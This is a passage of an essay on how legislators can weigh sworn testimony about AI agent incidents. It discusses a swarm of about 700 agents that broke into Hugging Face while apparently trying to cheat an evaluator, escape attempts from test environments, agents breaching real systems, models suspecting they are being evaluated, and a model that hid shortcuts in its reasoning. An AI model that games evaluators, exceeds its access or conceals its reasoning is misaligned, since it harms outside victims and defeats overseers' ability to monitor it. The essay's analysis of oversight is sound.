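3. **Classification.** GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts and listed the entries that fitted the definition, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5 for each. The results indicated that about 700 agents had taken part.
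4. **Publication.** METR and Redwood Research published the figure on 26 August, after OpenAI had commented on their drafts.
5. **Testimony.** Painter, who had not worked on the transcripts himself, repeated it under oath.

The collection step is fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in their collection. With a sample of that size, the collection could still be missing the agents that wrote nearly 5 percent of messages, but a gap that small would not change anyone's view of the incident.

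The definition and the classification deserve more questions. An agent that only searched for credentials counts the same as one that ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Liu reported that, according to the testimony, about 700 agents "participated in compromising Hugging Face", which a reader could easily take to mean 700 successful intruders. The software made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A senator could have asked Painter how many of the 700 classifications a person had checked and how many of those were wrong.

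Nobody seems to have asked about another discrepancy either. Kokotajlo told the same hearing that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was "about a thousand strong". He may have been rounding down the 1,200 agents on the message board, or speaking loosely about the 700. Neither he nor the other sworn witness was necessarily lying, but they gave the senators different sizes for the same group.

Other people could repeat the count, which is its main advantage over most testimony. OpenAI still has the transcripts, so it could let a second evaluator apply the same definition with a different model. Hugging Face can confirm the intrusion from its own records, but it would probably struggle to count the agents because they shared stolen credentials and an outside machine.

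Painter's claims about motive are harder to check than his count, because his view that the attack grew out of a larger effort to cheat rests on the investigators' reading of the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the evaluator or get its source code. Roughly 30 percent mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, which is closer to OpenAI's explanation. The investigators also said the two motives were often ambiguous. Painter's summary fits the majority of agents, but hearing about the 30 percent would have helped senators understand why OpenAI saw the attack differently.

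Witnesses can also leave out the sample behind a claim. Kokotajlo told senators that the agents knew their actions were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues had strong evidence for this, including direct quotations, but their systematic check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The claim is probably right for most of the agents involved, but a committee that wanted to know how many knew would need a larger check.

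### Kokotajlo's estimate of 50 percent by the end of 2028

Kokotajlo also told the senators that AI companies could automate the whole process of AI research "any year now". He said, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028."

The 50 percent estimate reached the committee much more directly than the figure of 700, because Kokotajlo was both its source and the witness. No one could have distorted it in between, but there are also no underlying records to inspect. He supported it with facts about the present, including that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A committee could check those facts with the companies, but getting from them to 50 percent is a matter of his judgement.

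Cross-examination could establish whether Kokotajlo had given the same estimate elsewhere, what he meant by automating AI research, and which evidence would change his mind. It could expose a careless forecast or an undisclosed interest, but it could not verify the estimate. Because he presented it as a guess, it would be false testimony only if he did not believe it, and a prosecutor would find that almost impossible to prove.

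Waiting until 2029 would not settle the matter either. Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. A lower score is better. For a forecast of 50 percent, the two possible scores are:

- (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 if companies automate AI research in time;
- (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 if they do not.

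A single forecast of 50 percent gets the same score whether or not the event happens, so it can never prove especially good or bad. To judge a forecaster, a committee would need a record of many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave 50 percent to each of 20 unrelated events, about 10 should happen, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 6 to 14. Few people have made 20 comparable forecasts about the automation of AI research.

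Members can still get a more testable forecast by asking about earlier milestones. The hearing took place about 27 months before the end of 2028. If the chance of success were the same every month, a 50 percent chance over the whole period would imply about a 27 percent chance by the end of September 2027. Kokotajlo did not assume a constant monthly chance, and he might well expect it to rise as models improve. If members asked for his own figure for 2027 and the signs he would expect to see by then, the committee would have something to check before it was too late to act.

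Legislators have to plan for the future, so forecasts belong at hearings. If someone who has worked on the subject for years gives an event a 50 percent chance, that is a good reason to prepare for it, even for a senator who thinks the estimate is much too high. But members should also hear from forecasters who disagree, because one witness's estimate doesn't show the range of expert opinion.

### Why 44 known incidents give no rate

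METR had documented 44 agent incidents by May 2026, as The Decoder noted. The true total depends on how many incidents escaped notice:

total incidents = known incidents ÷ share detected

| Assumed share detected | Total implied by 44 known incidents |
|---|---|
| All | 44 |
| Half | 88 |
| One in ten | 440 |
| One in a hundred | 4,400 |

All these detection rates are illustrative assumptions. No one has measured the real rate, and it probably varies by type of incident. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives examples of deceptive behaviour that include erasing evidence and choosing approaches that reduce the risk of getting caught. Incidents in which agents did these things successfully would not be among the 44, so the known incidents probably make agents look clumsier than they are.

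The same problem affects trends. Suppose that 440 incidents happen every year, and that companies go from detecting one in ten to detecting half. The number of known incidents would rise from 44 to 220 a year without any change in the agents' behaviour. A committee that saw this fivefold increase after a new reporting law might wrongly conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

A rate also needs a denominator, the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. Four days before the Senate hearing, *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many incidents. That is far more than METR's 44, but the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and in some of those runs testers were deliberately trying to make the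 models misbehave. The incidents also included failed attempts to get around safeguards, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Depending on which test an executive cites, truthful testimony could give a senator very different impressions of how AI models behave. In one set of Anthropic's experiments, its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. In a review of its past cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that models had reached real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 percent. The first rate is roughly 350 times the second, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. The experiments counted escape attempts on tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. The review covered a variety of tests and models, and counted only actual breaches that the company had found.

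Differing definitions make incidents even harder to compare. According to Ezell and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development calls an event an AI incident only if it leads to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. An agent that tries and fails to break into a website would be at most a hazard under these definitions, but METR might count it as an incident. Public databases cannot easily resolve this difference because they rely on voluntary reports and usually lack the agent's reasoning.

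Statisticians can estimate how many incidents were missed by comparing two separate searches of the same logs. Suppose OpenAI found 40 incidents, an evaluator found 30, and 20 appeared on both lists. The evaluator would have found half of OpenAI's incidents, which suggests that it found about half of all incidents, for a total of around 60. This estimate would be too low if both searchers tend to miss the same well-hidden incidents. Even so, a committee would learn more from two such searches than from one company's count.

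### Limits that come from the models

Even a truthful company with complete records may not know how its models behave when nobody is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

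The result makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. For example, a model might misbehave only when it has not thought about being tested, and then in only one run in 100. If it thought about being tested in 96 percent of runs, 1,000 runs would include only about 40 in which it might misbehave, and the testers would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If they saw none, an executive could truthfully testify under oath that the model had passed 1,000 safety tests.

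The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this concern. Kokotajlo told senators that the models involved had apparently had some alignment training and "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations". He hedged the claim, and OpenAI could easily confirm or correct it. If he is right, legislators at a hearing in June could have heard about those scores and learned nothing about the attack in July.

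Investigators can look beyond test scores to a model's written reasoning, but training can make that less informative too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but that did not mean it took fewer, as the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

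If Google had published only the 61 percent fall, a committee would reasonably have concluded that the model had improved a lot. The number would have been accurate, and Google might have drawn the same conclusion. To interpret it, members would have needed to know how Google trained the model and how often it took shortcuts without disclosing them. One training run does not show how common this problem is, but it does show that visible misbehaviour can fall either because a model misbehaves less or because it more often misbehaves without disclosing it.

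Both findings affect claims about why an agent acted, or what it would do in a different situation, more than claims about what it did. An investigator can often establish what an agent did from network records and the systems it touched, even if its reasoning is missing or misleading. The other claims depend much more on its reasoning and test results. If future models write down less of their reasoning, an investigator could still count the agents in an attack, but might not be able to tell senators what the agents were trying to do.

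### Limits that come from the forum

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reasons to wait for complaints ("fire alarms") rather than search for problems itself ("police patrols"). On a patrol, members spend most of their time examining agencies that have done nothing wrong, and voters give them little credit for it. When Congress waits for complaints, other people do much of the work of finding problems, and members can take credit for helping those who complain. Congress's apparent neglect of oversight might therefore be a sensible use of limited time.

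Congress also conducts patrols. Joel Aberbach's *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) found that oversight rose from about 8 percent of committee hearing and meeting days in the first half of 1961 to about 25 percent in the first half of 1983. But those committees were mostly watching federal agencies, which had to send them budgets and reports. Committees receive nothing similar from AI developers.

Fire alarms work only if someone outside the company notices the problem. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed Claude's intrusions. An agent that fakes a test result inside its developer's own systems may have no outside victim. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, added that legislators can learn from an alarm if the person raising it shares their interests or would be penalized for a false one. METR could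 lose both its reputation and its access if it made a false accusation. That makes its warnings more credible, but the risk to its access could also discourage it from raising a true alarm.

Members also speak at hearings for reasons other than learning. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park studied 12,820 transcripts of House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. She defined grandstanding as using a hearing to send a political message rather than to gather information. People rated a sample of members' statements, and Park used their ratings to train a program that scored the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had less power over legislation, for example when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Democrats were in that position throughout 2026.

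In *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), Park found that House members who grandstanded more tended to gain votes at the next election. If so, asking members to grandstand less is unlikely to achieve much. A senator may gain more from a five-minute speech about China than from a good question about a classifier's error rate, because few voters will hear about the question.

The choice of witnesses also affects what members learn, and a chair who mainly wants to make a point can choose witnesses who support it. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. The study found that some kinds of witness provided more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations influenced whom committees invited.

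These studies do not show that hearings are worthless. Park's score measures the style of a statement, and an aggressive speech can end with a question that gets a useful admission. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a House hearing on AI and authoritarian governments. He found that most of the talk was rhetoric about winning, but that there were also "some excellent questions" and signs that members were beginning to take advanced AI seriously. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the AI hearings since 2023, where a few good exchanges produced most of the useful evidence.

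### Evidence that hearings change conduct or law

In *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), Brian Feinstein compared federal agency failings that committees had examined at hearings with similar failings that they had not. The failings examined at hearings were less likely to recur. The comparison is helpful because it looks at what happened after the hearings, but committees may choose problems that agencies were already ready to fix. Congress also controls agencies' budgets, a form of pressure it lacks over a private developer.

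Hearings can also affect public opinion. In *Investigating the President*, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler (2014) combined data on more than 3,500 investigative hearings with over 50 years of polls. An extra 20 days of hearings investigating the president in a month was associated with a drop of about 2.5 points in the president's approval rating. A survey experiment supported the finding. A company that depends on customers, investors and government goodwill might fear similar damage, but there is much less research of this kind on companies.

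For companies, most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Three of the best known suggest that documents do much of the work:

- **Banking, 1933.** Ferdinand Pecora, the Senate Banking Committee's chief counsel, used banks' own records to question their executives. Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, resigned within a week of testifying. Congress passed major banking and securities laws in 1933 and 1934, though the Depression would probably have led to some reform anyway.
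- **Tobacco, 1994.** Seven chief executives told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Justice Department investigated possible perjury but never charged them. Leaked company documents did more damage. They included a 1963 memo in which a tobacco company's top lawyer called nicotine "an addictive drug". The largest companies agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009.
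- **Backpage, 2017.** After winning its court case for the company's records, the Senate's investigations subcommittee reported that Backpage had deleted words from advertisements that suggested crimes, including the sale of children for sex. The company closed its adult section the night before the hearing, where its executives refused to answer questions. Congress passed a law on websites that facilitate sex trafficking the next year.

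These are famous successes, so they help show how hearings work but are weak evidence of how often they do. The tobacco executives' testimony is especially relevant to AI because saying "I believe" protected them from prosecution, much as it would protect an executive who testified that they believed a model was safe. Their sworn statements were still useful because, once the documents came out, anyone could compare what the executives had told Congress with what their companies had known for decades.

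It is too early to measure the effect of the 2026 hearings on AI developers, and timing alone could mislead. Mills reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training on its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI said it had received Josh Hawley's invitation to testify only the day before. But OpenAI and outside researchers had also just disclosed that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website, which seems a much more likely reason for the pause than the invitation. To check, a committee could request the internal messages in which OpenAI's leaders made the decision.
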